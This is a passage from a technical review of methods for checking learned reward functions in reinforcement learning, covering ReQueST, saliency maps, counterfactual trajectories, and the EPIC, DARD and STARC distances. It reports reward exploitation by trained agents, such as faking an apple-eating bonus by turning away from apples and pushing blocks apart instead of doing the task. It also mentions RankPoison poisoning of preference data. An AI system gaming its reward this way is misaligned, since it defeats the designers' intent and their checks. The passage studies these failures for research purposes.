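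The search also found and corrected a mistake in the reward model. The initial demonstrations showed neutral states near the starting corner and good states further up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated from these and predicted even higher rewards beyond the goal in the same direction, so the first high-reward queries were in the upper right corner. After the simulated user labelled those states neutral, later high-reward queries clustered inside the goal.

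Reddy and colleagues measured such mistakes by the false-positive rate, the share of neutral or unsafe states that the model classified as good. They calculated it on a fixed dataset of 100 expert and 100 random trajectories. Only ReQueST reduced the rate to a low level. A low rate does not guarantee that a planner cannot exploit the model, because the planner needs only one overrated region, and the dataset may not include that region.

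The size of ReQueST's advantage depends heavily on the task design, because the team deliberately put the danger where the other methods would rarely go. When they tested the reward models from the original starting corner, ReQueST only matched the other methods or did worse. Labelling positions drawn uniformly from the whole map also taught the reward model about the task, though it took more labels. Much of the benefit therefore came from being able to request labels for distant positions, and less from optimising which positions to label.

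In an ablation on the navigation task, removing only the high-reward queries did not hurt performance, while removing the uncertainty queries did. The high-reward search found a real error, but the other queries could apparently correct it too.

### When realistic queries work better

Each navigation query was a single step from the starting corner to any position on the map, which was physically impossible because the agent could move only 0.01 units per step in a square with sides of length 1. This did no harm, because the simulated user looked only at where the step ended, and the agent could reach every position by taking more steps. Realistic queries failed here, as the team had intended, but one lasting a few hundred steps could probably have reached the trap.

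Car Racing, a top-down video game, gave the opposite result. The true reward favours driving onto new stretches of road and penalises leaving it. Queries worked best at λ = ∞, where they started from a recorded image and followed the learned dynamics for 50 steps. Without the realism constraint, the search scored higher on its objectives but produced less realistic images, and one novelty query moved towards the white void beyond the edge of the map. Reddy and colleagues suggest that realism matters more here because the training and test conditions were similar and users may struggle to interpret unnatural images.

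ReQueST outperformed the other methods in Car Racing, mainly because the other methods' queries lacked variety and rarely showed the car off the road. Removing the low-reward queries hurt performance most. In the published example of a high-reward query, the car drove down the road and took a turn, which is good driving. In this task, the search seems to have helped more by supplying examples of bad driving than by exposing bad driving that the reward model overrated.

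All these experiments used three random seeds. A simulated user computed the labels from the true reward, so the experiments did not test whether people can judge invented trajectories.

### The same method with real people

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with paid contractors. The agent sees a simulated 3D arena from a first-person view and should collect three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, it can fall off the edge of the arena. In another, it must not touch two blocks. The distance between these blocks determines the reward that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives.

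The dynamics model was trained on 15,000 recordings of people exploring the arena, which took 160 person-hours to collect. Labelling took another 10 person-hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how good the situation was at every moment, from −1 to 1. The first 500 clips came from random actions in the dynamics model. For the next 200, the search backpropagated through the reward and dynamics models to adjust the actions, either maximizing or minimizing the predicted reward.

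In the version with the edge, the resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average, compared with one for random movement. An ordinary agent trained on the true reward collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, mostly from contractors' mistakes while exploring. In the version with blocks, the ordinary agent learned to raise its reward by pushing the blocks apart without collecting any apples. Only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task.

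These results show that people can label invented trajectories well enough to train a useful agent, at least in this arena, but not how much the search contributed. Rahtz and colleagues varied the total number of clips and found that performance levelled off at around 250, but the clips in that test came from both rounds. Comparing the searched clips with an equal number of additional random ones would have isolated the search's benefit.

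The agent also found an exploit that the search had missed. Contractors scored a situation by the distance to the nearest apple, so a perfect copy of their labels would have rewarded standing beside an apple forever. To prevent this, the team added a programmed bonus of 100 for eating an apple. The agent received the bonus whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or below within 15 steps, as it should when an apple disappears. Sometimes the agent triggered the bonus without eating, by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away so that the predicted reward dropped, then looked back and repeated the move.

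In a plan of 100 steps with a discount of 0.99, even a reward of 1 at every step adds up to only about 63, so a single early bonus outweighed everything else. The published search algorithm maximises the reward network's output without the bonus, so it does not search for this behaviour. A search can protect against exploitation only if it maximises the same quantity as the agent.

Test error on held-out labels predicted the agent's performance poorly, much as accuracy had in the robot experiments of Tien and colleagues. Rahtz and colleagues attribute this partly to inconsistent labels and partly to the clips covering different states from those the agent visits. They learned more by steering through the simulated arena by hand while watching a graph of the predicted reward, but this was too slow for comparing many models. They eventually chose the reward model's settings by running agents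 in the actual environment, which defeats much of the purpose when running a bad agent is dangerous.

Apples also flickered in and out of the simulated images, and the predicted reward rose and fell with them. A trajectory found by searching through both the learned simulator and the reward model can exploit errors in either one, so a high score may come from a flaw in the simulator.

### Gradient maps, blurred images and hand-made inputs

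Researchers can also examine what a reward network responds to without searching for what it rates highest. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) adapted methods from image recognition to do this and tested them in gridworlds and Atari games, but not in continuous control. They trained the reward networks directly on the true reward at each step of an expert's play. This should be much easier than learning from human comparisons, which makes the mistakes they found more striking.

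A gradient map shows how much the reward would change if each input changed slightly. It is in effect the first step of an adversarial search, without the change to the input. In one gridworld, an agent receives 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise, and the goal is in either the top left or the bottom right corner. Computing the true reward requires comparing the images before and after a move, because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. The gradient map showed that the learned reward network used almost only the image after the move.

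From this, Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if it was not. They tested the guess with hand-made images that could not occur in the original game. With no goal in the image, the network output about 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two goals, one covered by the agent, it output about 0 instead of 1. Adding many goals produced a large negative reward.

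Despite these errors, policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward in a new version of the grid with goals in both corners. The learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal still earned the most. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same network would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would go to that object and earn no true reward.

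The Atari experiments used occlusion maps, which blur one part of the image at a time and record how much the reward changes. The reward network for Breakout responded mostly to the ball, but the one for Seaquest, a submarine game, responded to the score display. The displayed score in Seaquest changes as soon as the player earns a point, whereas in Breakout it changes one step later, too late for the network to use it to predict reward. With the score removed, the Breakout reward stayed accurate, but the Seaquest reward became noisy.

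The next table shows the true returns of policies trained with and without the score on screen. All the learned rewards came from networks trained with the score visible.

| Game | Score display | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

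With the score removed, the return under the learned reward fell by 24 per cent in Seaquest and 37 per cent in Breakout, although the occlusion maps suggest a larger drop in Seaquest. Removing the score also hurt the policies trained on the true reward, so the display may have helped the policies themselves. Differences this small may also be due to chance. The maps correctly predicted when the reward network's output would change, but not how well a policy would perform.

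Gradient maps can also give false reassurance. In the spinning-robot example, the gradient for distance is 20 times as large as that for spin, so a map would show spin as almost irrelevant. The map would be accurate for ordinary states but would miss the exploit.

### Counterfactual trajectories

Inputs made by hand take time to create, and some could never occur in the environment. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) generates inputs automatically and uses only behaviour that is possible in the environment. The method takes part of a trajectory and generates a different sequence of actions from the same first state. The user sees both versions with their average learned rewards and can infer which behaviour the reward favours.

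The method searches for alternative trajectories that score well on a weighted sum of six criteria, including a large difference in reward, similarity to the original trajectory and short length. One version uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. A simpler version makes a few deviations from the original, then follows the trained policy again.

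The test used a reward learned by AIRL in a gridworld where an agent rescues people from a burning building. Wehner and colleagues evaluated the explanations without human judges. They trained a neural network on 800 pairs described by 46 hand-chosen features and measured how well it predicted the learned reward on unseen pairs. Tree search produced the most informative pairs, followed by the simpler method and then random alternatives. The correlation between predicted and actual rewards was at most 0.60, so the network missed much of what the reward depended on.

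The explanations would probably help a person notice some errors, but they are not designed to find the worst ones. The search favours large differences in reward in either direction. The trajectories from tree search also averaged only 2.8 steps, so an exploit that raises the reward only after many steps, such as building up speed, would be hard to see in them.

### Small perturbations of the reward network

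None of these studies runs the smallest search, in which ε limits the change to a recorded state. Non-exhaustive searches of preprints found no study that applies it to the reward network itself in a control task. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike and colleagues had already proposed training agents to find a reward model's weaknesses, including the smallest perturbation that leads to an unacceptable outcome. A user would review the failures and add them to the training data, though they warned that this might require more data than is practical to collect.

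Many reinforcement learning papers study adversarial attacks on something other than the reward function, most commonly the policy's observations. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), for example, perturbations with a size limit of 0.075 cut the average return of a standard policy in Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, from about 3,168 to 734. The policy acted badly because it received false information about the robot's body, and the attack did not test the reward function.

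*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) describes an attack that looks more like the missing experiment, because it chooses the false observation that maximises expected reward. But the gradient passes through the policy and a critic, a network that estimates future reward, and the false observation goes to the policy. The policy then earns high reward while breaking a separate safety limit. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that other attacks don't change the observations and instead disturb the robot's movement, for instance by applying forces to it.

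Attacks on labels and on the reward signal test how well a learner copes with bad data or rewards, but they do not search a trained reward network for states it overrates. Attacks on labels happen before the reward model exists. For example, the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes RankPoison, which corrupts selected preference data to push a reward model towards a chosen goal, such as longer text. Attacks on the reward signal change the number that reaches the learner. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021) considers an adversary that sometimes alters the reward when the agent reaches its goal, and *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a random amount to HalfCheetah's reward whenever it is zero or negative.

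Limiting how steeply a learned reward can change is a defence against small perturbations. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) studies this limit. If the steepness never exceeds L, a perturbation of size ε can change the reward by at most Lε. However, training enforces the limit only on samples, so it isn't guaranteed to hold everywhere.

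Even a perfect guarantee would not stop the illustrative robot from spinning. Its learned reward has a steepness of about 1.001 everywhere, so no small perturbation raises the reward by much more than ε, and spinning at 200 still earns more than standing on the target. A norm-bounded test would be better suited to catching a reward that jumps between nearly identical states, like the predictions that fluctuated with the shimmering apples.

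### What a found input proves

A learned reward can score a bad state highly without being wrong. A reward learned from comparisons or demonstrations may contain a shaping term, which makes almost no difference to the ranking of full-length runs from the same start. But in a 50-step clip with a discount of 0.99, the final state's term still counts for about 61 per cent of its full value, so a clip can score highly just because of where it ends. ReQueST mostly avoids this ambiguity because its labels give each type of step a fixed reward.

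A complete trajectory is stronger evidence if it starts where the robot normally starts and runs in the actual simulator. If it has a higher return than a competent policy's trajectory under the learned reward but a lower return under the true one, it shows the same reversal that Tien and colleagues looked for in trained policies, without the need to train a policy on the learned reward. A policy trained on that reward may still not learn this trajectory, because some good behaviour could have an even higher learned return.

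Reinforcement learning may also never discover the trajectory, for example if it requires a precise sequence of unusual actions. To test this, a researcher could train some policies from the normal starting states and others from states along the trajectory the search found. If only the second group exploits the reward, the exploit is real but hard to reach, and a more powerful algorithm might reach it.

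An unsuccessful search does not prove that the reward overrates nothing, because following the gradient can end at a minor peak and gives no direction where the reward is flat. Rahtz and colleagues suspected that this would make searching harder with reward models that respond only when the agent eats an apple, but their models of this kind were too poor to test it.

Whether a policy can reach an overrated state also depends on the environment, which can change while the reward stays the same. The picture without a goal never occurred in the original gridworld of Michaud and colleagues, but an agent could produce it if an object that removed the goals were added. In ReQueST's navigation task, the trap was far from the agent's start during reward learning and close to it in the test. An error in an unreachable state does no harm until the state becomes reachable, so it matters most to someone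 who plans to use the reward with a different robot or in different surroundings.

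## Judging a reward without training a policy: distance measures and theory

Testing a learned reward by retraining takes a lot of compute. In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues trained 50 relearners for every sampler budget, and their results still apply to only one algorithm in one environment. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that in fields such as autonomous driving and healthcare, researchers often can't run an experimental policy just to learn how good its reward was. If they know the true reward, they can instead compare it with the learned one on a batch of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. If this comparison predicts how well a new policy would do, they can skip most of the training runs.

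A useful distance between two rewards has to measure only the differences that affect behaviour. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't do this. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give the extreme case of a reward multiplied by a tiny number and the same scaled reward with its sign flipped. Subtraction shows almost no difference between the two, but they rank all policies in opposite orders.

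### How EPIC works

EPIC, or Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, does this in two steps. The first replaces each reward with a canonical version from which any potential shaping has cancelled out:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

The capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random and independently of one another. If shaping raises the potential of state $s$ by 1, the reward for any move out of $s$ falls by 1. The average reward for leaving $s$, which the formula subtracts, also falls by 1, so the two changes cancel. The term with $R(s',A,S')$ cancels the effect of the next state's potential in the same way, and the last term removes constant shifts.

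The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward makes no difference. The distance is

$$D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=1-2D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}^{2}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 1 for exactly opposed rewards, and 0.707, not 0.5, for unrelated rewards. A distance of 0.2 still means a correlation of 0.92.

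Gleave and colleagues first checked the measure on rewards written by hand. In a 3-by-3 grid, a sparse reward and a shaped version of it looked quite different but were at distance 0. Two other rewards were 0.27 apart, although they had the same best policy when every move succeeded. When the agent sometimes slipped, one of these two rewards made it worthwhile to take a detour to avoid a cell worth −4, and the other did not. Retraining in the grid without slipping would not have revealed this difference.

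They also tried a simpler measure, the correlation between the two rewards' episode returns. Ibarz and colleagues had used much the same idea when they plotted learned against true reward in Atari. In a task where an agent moves along a line from a random starting point, two equivalent rewards were 0.56 apart by this measure, because the potential of the starting state changes from one episode to the next. They were less than 0.001 apart by EPIC. A rough EPIC estimate took 17 seconds.

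### Predicting which rewards can train a policy

The main experiment used the point-agent maze from Fu and colleagues. Gleave and colleagues learned four rewards from synthetic data: one by regression on the true reward at each step, one from comparisons, and two by AIRL, with and without actions as an input. They wrote a fifth reward, Mirage, by hand to fool the distance measures. It equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal.

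The table shows EPIC distances from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and the true returns of new policies, averaged over nine seeds. The last column is for a maze with the wall moved.

| Reward | Random policy's transitions | Expert's transitions | Mixture | Return | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
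| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Among the learned rewards, the distance separated the two that could train a policy from the two that could not, whichever transitions it used. It also predicted the results in the changed maze, even though all the transitions came from the original one. It did not predict finer differences. The comparison-based reward was further from the true reward than the regression reward was, but did better with the wall moved. This was a fairly easy test, since it covered only four learned rewards in one maze, two of them good and two very bad.

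Both AIRL rewards are cases of relearning failure. The samplers trained alongside them had returns of −5.4 and −5.1, close to the best possible, while new policies in the same maze reached only −27.3 and −30.7. These failures conflict with the findings of Fu and colleagues, whose state-only AIRL reward reliably trained new policies even after the wall moved. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions the sampler took but failed on those an untrained policy takes. The distances in the expert column fit that explanation poorly. An expert's transitions should resemble those of a sampler that performs almost as well, so the distances there should be small, but they were 0.52 and 0.93. A distance of 0.93 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.73.

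The measure can fail on a reward like Mirage, which overrates one spot. On a random policy's transitions, Mirage looked closer to the true reward than any learned reward did, because random movement rarely reaches that spot. The expert has no reason to go there either. Only the mixture of expert and random actions exposed the error, since the expert's actions carried the agent round the wall and the random ones pushed it off course. Anyone choosing a coverage distribution for a real learned reward would have to cover the overrated spot without knowing where it is.

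### The regret bound

Regret is the true return lost by following one policy instead of the best one. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits it. If $\pi_A^*$ is optimal for the true reward $R_A$ and $\pi_B^*$ for the learned reward $R_B$, then

$$J_A(\pi_A^*)-J_A(\pi_B^*)\ \le\ \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B),$$

where $J_A$ is the true return and $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the size of the true reward. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a discount below 1. The number K describes how well the chosen transitions cover what the two policies do: at no point in an episode may either policy make a transition more than K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. A second version covers continuous spaces, with a smoothness assumption on the rewards and a different measure of coverage in place of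 K.

The guarantee is loose. If the true reward is always 1 or −1, so that its size is 1, and the discount is 0.99, the bound is 1,600 times K times the distance. No policy can lose more than 200 in such a task, so the bound is informative only if the distance is below 0.125/K, and K is never less than 1. Spreading the coverage evenly over all conceivable transitions keeps K below the number of states squared times the number of actions, but that limit is 800,000 in a grid of 400 cells with five actions.

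Mirage doesn't contradict the theorem, because its best policy spends its time at a spot that the random policy almost never visits. This makes K enormous, so the bound allows a large loss. Finding K requires knowing where the best policy for the learned reward goes, and the distance was meant to avoid searching for that policy. Broad coverage is the practical substitute, but it doesn't give a guarantee strong enough to be useful.

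Two more limits matter for retraining. First, the theorem concerns optimal policies, so it does not describe a relearner that stops halfway or never gets beyond random behavior. The sparse and dense rewards in the small grid are at distance 0, though this kind of shaping can determine whether an algorithm learns a task quickly or never learns it. EPIC ignores shaping by design, so it cannot detect when a reward lacks guidance. Second, the bound works in only one direction, so a large distance does not prove that a policy will do badly. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance could prove this for every environment. For example, if the next state never depends on the action, all policies do equally well under any reward.

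### The same rewards on different transitions

Tien and colleagues measured EPIC distances for some of the misidentified rewards in their robot tasks, separately on the reward's training data and on the steps taken during reinforcement learning. They used Gleave and colleagues' definition and mentioned no changes, so the formula above converts their distances to correlations, shown here in brackets.

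| Comparison | Reward model | Reward's training data | Reinforcement learning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | Smaller | 0.233 (0.89) | 0.598 (0.28) |
| Network size | Larger | 0.210 (0.91) | 0.707 (0.00) |
| Labels, Feeding | Error-free | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.130 (0.97) |
| Labels, Feeding | Stochastic | 0.136 (0.96) | 0.164 (0.95) |
| Inputs, Feeding | Complete | 0.165 (0.95) | 0.309 (0.81) |
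| Inputs, Feeding | Food hidden | 0.684 (0.06) | 0.699 (0.02) |

The larger network had three hidden layers of 256 units, and the smaller one had two, with 128 and 64 units. The larger network was slightly closer to the true reward on the training data, but its output had no linear relation to the true reward on the steps that reinforcement learning produced. A researcher comparing the two by their distance on the training data would have chosen the wrong network.

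The stochastic labels reversed the order in the same way, but the result is less impressive because all four correlations lie between 0.94 and 0.97 and come from only three seeds. The policies differed far more than the correlations did, so the distance gave the right order on the second set of steps but did not show how serious the problem was.

When the food was hidden, by contrast, the distance on the training data was enough to identify the bad reward without training a policy. The likely reason is that a network that cannot detect spilled food misjudges ordinary recordings, many of which contain spills, while the faults in the other rewards mattered mostly in behaviour that the recordings lacked.

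Even on the steps from reinforcement learning, no single distance threshold separates the rewards that train good policies from those that don't. In Feeding, the reward with complete inputs had a distance of 0.309 and trained policies that succeeded 97 per cent of the time, while the reward from stochastic labels had a distance of only 0.164 and its policies did badly. The reward with complete inputs and the one from error-free labels appear to be the same model, since their distances on the training data and their divergence figures are identical. Yet the model's distance on the reinforcement learning steps was 0.130 in one comparison and 0.309 in the other, presumably because the steps came from different policies.

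Part of the trouble is that correlation depends on how much the true reward varies in the data. For a reward that depends only on the current state, the canonical version reduces to $\gamma R(s')$ minus a constant, so EPIC measures only the correlation over next states. In the spinning robot example, let the true reward be −d and the learned reward −d + 0.05ω, where d is the robot's distance from the target and ω its spin. If d and ω are independent in the training data, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the correlation is 0.9999 and the EPIC distance is 0.006. If a policy instead keeps the robot at about 5 from the target, so that the standard deviations are 0.1 for d and 20 for ω, the correlation drops to 0.10 and the EPIC distance rises to 0.67, even though the formula for the learned reward hasn't changed.

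The effect can also make a good reward look bad. If a policy has reached its target and stays there, the true reward barely changes from step to step, so small errors in the network can dominate the remaining variation. A distance of 0.707 on a policy's own steps is therefore a reason to check the true return, but does not prove exploitation by itself.

### A larger distance without a worse policy

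McKinney and colleagues found that in a 10 by 10 grid, the EPIC distance grew late in training, but new agents trained on the learned reward did as well as before. They measured the distance over two coverage distributions, one uniform over all feasible transitions and one from a fairly random expert. Both are much broader than the transitions a trained policy would take.

A calculation with invented errors shows how this can happen. Suppose the learned reward is exactly right at the goal and random in the other 99 cells, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Over uniformly chosen cells, its correlation with the true reward is about 0.71, which gives a distance of 0.38. The state-only AIRL reward in the maze, whose policies failed, had a similar distance of 0.40. But the highest of 99 such random values is usually about 2.5, so an agent that can stay at the goal and collect 10 per step has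 no reason to stop anywhere else, and its regret is zero. The distance includes the errors in every cell, even though they would change the best policy only if one were large enough to make stopping elsewhere worthwhile.

The gridworld result is consistent with the theory, because the bound allows it. It also means that researchers cannot use a rising distance as a proxy for a relearning failure when they decide how long to train a sampler.

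### Staying close to transitions that can happen

EPIC computes the canonical reward by pairing states at random, so it evaluates the reward network on transitions that the robot cannot make. Gleave and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a transition that is impossible now may become possible in a new environment. But a neural network trained on real movement gives close to arbitrary outputs for impossible transitions, such as Wulfe and colleagues' example of a household robot teleporting across a room.

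Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, keeps the Pearson step and changes the first one:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

The next states now come from a model of the environment. $S'$ is a state the robot could reach from $s$, and $S''$ is one it could reach from $s'$. The shaping terms still cancel. The last term pairs $S'$ with $S''$, which may not be one step apart but are at least close together.

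They tested both measures in two simulations, one of them a version of Reacher with an added reward for reaching the goal. For each reward, the table gives its distance from the true reward on a random policy's transitions and the average return, over five seeds, of policies trained on it. The "noisy if impossible" reward is equivalent to the true reward on every feasible transition and returns random numbers on the rest.

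| Reward in Reacher | EPIC | DARD | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noisy if impossible | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Regression, impossible transitions included in training | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The noisy reward confirms the diagnosis, because policies trained on it did as well as policies trained on the true reward, even though the EPIC distance between the two rewards was large. Training the regression network on impossible transitions also lowered its EPIC distance from 0.182 to 0.027 without improving the policy.

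By EPIC distance, the comparison-based reward was slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward was, although the comparison-based reward produced a far worse policy. The two distances differ by 0.017, with standard errors of about 0.011 and 0.004, so it is fairer to describe this as a failure to distinguish the rewards than as a wrong ranking. DARD separated them by a margin several times its standard error.

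DARD distances are of little use for comparing rewards across tasks. In the other simulation, where an agent has to reach a goal among bouncing balls, the comparison-based reward had a distance of 0.110, yet policies trained on it earned 10.8, more than the 9.6 earned by policies trained on the true reward. In Reacher, policies lost more than half the return at a smaller distance of 0.064. DARD can help rank rewards within a task, but a user with only one learned reward could not tell from its distance whether it would train poor policies.

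DARD also fails in a setting common in robotics. If time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, all the transitions the robot could make from a given state earn nearly the same reward. DARD subtracts that shared part and compares the small remainders, which are mostly noise from the network. In the maze that Gleave and colleagues used, the regression reward had a distance of 0.195 under DARD and 0.015 under EPIC. When Wulfe and colleagues made the time steps five times as long, the DARD distance dropped to 0.016. They had lengthened the steps in Reacher and added the goal reward for the same reason, so the Reacher results come from a version of the task that suits the method. HalfCheetah also has short steps and a smooth reward, so DARD might well have trouble there too.

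### STARC and the worst case

Skalse and colleagues approached the problem from the theory. They wanted a distance that is small exactly when little can go wrong, and they defined "going wrong" more broadly than Gleave and colleagues. Suppose training on the learned reward $R_2$ moves an agent from any policy $\pi_1$ to any policy $\pi_2$ that $R_2$ rates at least as highly. A distance is sound if, for some constant U,

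$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\ \le\ U\Big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\Big)\,d(R_1,R_2).$$

The factor in brackets is the gap between the best and worst possible true returns, so the bound limits the loss as a share of that gap. Because the bound covers every pair of policies, it applies to half-trained relearners as well as optimal ones. A distance is complete if a similar inequality holds in the other direction, so that when the distance is large, some such change of policy would substantially reduce the true return.

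STARC distances have both properties. They differ from EPIC in what they cancel. Besides shaping, they ignore any change in how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. This also covers transitions that never happen, since they contribute nothing to the average. One version subtracts the value of a fixed policy π:

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S')-V^{\pi}(s)+\gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big],$$

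where $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that π expects from state $s$ under $R$, and $S'$ is drawn from the real dynamics. The method then divides by the size of the result and measures how far apart the two normalised rewards are. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in this sense, even though it has its own regret bound. EPIC's bound differs in that it multiplies the distance by the size of the true reward, which can be huge even when the choice of policy makes little difference to the return. For example, two rewards might both give 1,000 for an impossible jump and disagree about every move the robot can make. If the coverage includes the jump, their correlation is close to 1 and their EPIC distance close to 0, yet a policy trained on one may be the worst possible policy for the other.

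An experiment compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC distance above, which rose to 0.873 with a different norm. The experiment measured regret only for optimal policies.

The STARC distance is harder to estimate for simulated robots. It should run from 0 for equivalent rewards to 2 for opposite ones. In Reacher, estimates from samples were 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, 1.26 for a reward with a second, smaller target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward with its sign reversed. These values are in the right order, but sampling noise pushed all four towards the middle of the scale, so the shaped copy scored 0.90 even though it is equivalent to the true reward. Skalse and colleagues did not test learned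 rewards or train policies in Reacher, and their theorems assume finitely many states. STARC has the best theoretical basis of the three measures but the least evidence from robotics.

### Small average error, large regret

The most common check of a learned reward is its error on held-out data, rather than a distance measure or a retraining run. Skalse and colleagues object that optimising the reward changes the data. A small example shows how much harm this can do.

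An agent can stay at location A, where the true reward is 1 per step, or at location B, where it is 0. In the training data, B accounts for one step in 1,000. The reward model is correct about A but gives B a reward of 10. Its expected error, the average absolute difference from the true reward over the data, is only 0.001 × 10, or 0.01. Yet the best policy for the learned reward goes to B and stays there, earning a true reward of 0 per step instead of the 1 available at A.

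A smaller error would have prevented this. The model has to overrate B by more than 1 to change the best policy, so as long as B makes up a thousandth of the data, an expected error below 0.001 guarantees that the agent stays at A. The same reasoning works for any task with finitely many states and actions. Let every state-action pair have a probability of at least p in the data, and let the expected error be ε. The error on a single pair can't exceed ε/p, so the learned return of any policy is off by at most ε/(p(1 − γ)). The model can undervalue the best policy by this much and overvalue another by as much again, which gives

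$$\text{regret}\ \le\ \frac{2\varepsilon}{p\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

For any given data distribution that includes every pair, a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, but any given error still permits the worst outcome under some distributions. If B appears only once in 100,000 steps, the learned reward can overrate it by 100 with an expected error of only 0.001. Held-out data from the same source help to estimate ε but are almost no help in estimating p. In continuous control, no exact state has a positive probability, so the bound guarantees nothing without an assumption about how quickly the learned reward can change between neighbouring states.

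A common precaution is to penalise the new policy for departing from a reference policy, for example one that imitates the training data. For a single choice between A and B, with a penalty of β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best policy picks each option with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference policy picks B once in 1,000 times. With β = 1, the gap of 9 between the learned rewards multiplies the odds of B by about 8,100, and the new policy picks B 89 per cent of the time. With β = 3, the factor is about 20 and the new policy picks B about 2 per cent of the time, so a strong enough penalty does protect this agent.

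But the protection also depends on the data. If β stays at 3 but B is ten times rarer and overrated by 100 instead of 10, the expected error is still 0.01. The odds of B now grow by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁴, and the policy almost always picks it. Unless something caps the learned reward, no fixed penalty is safe for every data distribution with a small expected error. The failure of Tien and colleagues' penalty is weak evidence on this point, because the penalty relied on a classifier that the policies could exploit.

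### When the labels reflect regret

The comparisons so far have indicated which clip earned more reward, but people may judge differently. They might prefer a clip of a robot making excellent choices from a bad position to one of a robot wasting a good position, even if the second clip contains more reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what the usual method learns if labels reflect regret, meaning how far the robot's choices fall short of the best available, while the algorithm assumes that they reflect summed reward.

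The fitted network outputs the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)$, which measures how much return an action gives up compared with the best action in the same state. It is 0 for the best action and negative for all others. The loss function is the same whether the network learns rewards or advantages, so nothing in the training process shows which it has learned. The researchers then train a policy on these advantages as if they were rewards.

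For retraining on the same robot, this should be good news. The advantage can be written as

$$A^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')\big]-V^*(s),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return achievable from $s$. This is the true reward plus a shaping term, averaged over outcomes, so it ranks policies in the same order and its STARC distance from the true reward is zero. It is also much easier to learn from. If a robot earns 1 for reaching a goal three steps away and the discount is 0.9, the true reward is 0 for a first step in either direction. The advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −0.15 for a step away from it, so a beginner gets feedback at once. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* offers its analysis as a possible reason why the usual method works so well in practice when its assumption about people is a poor one.

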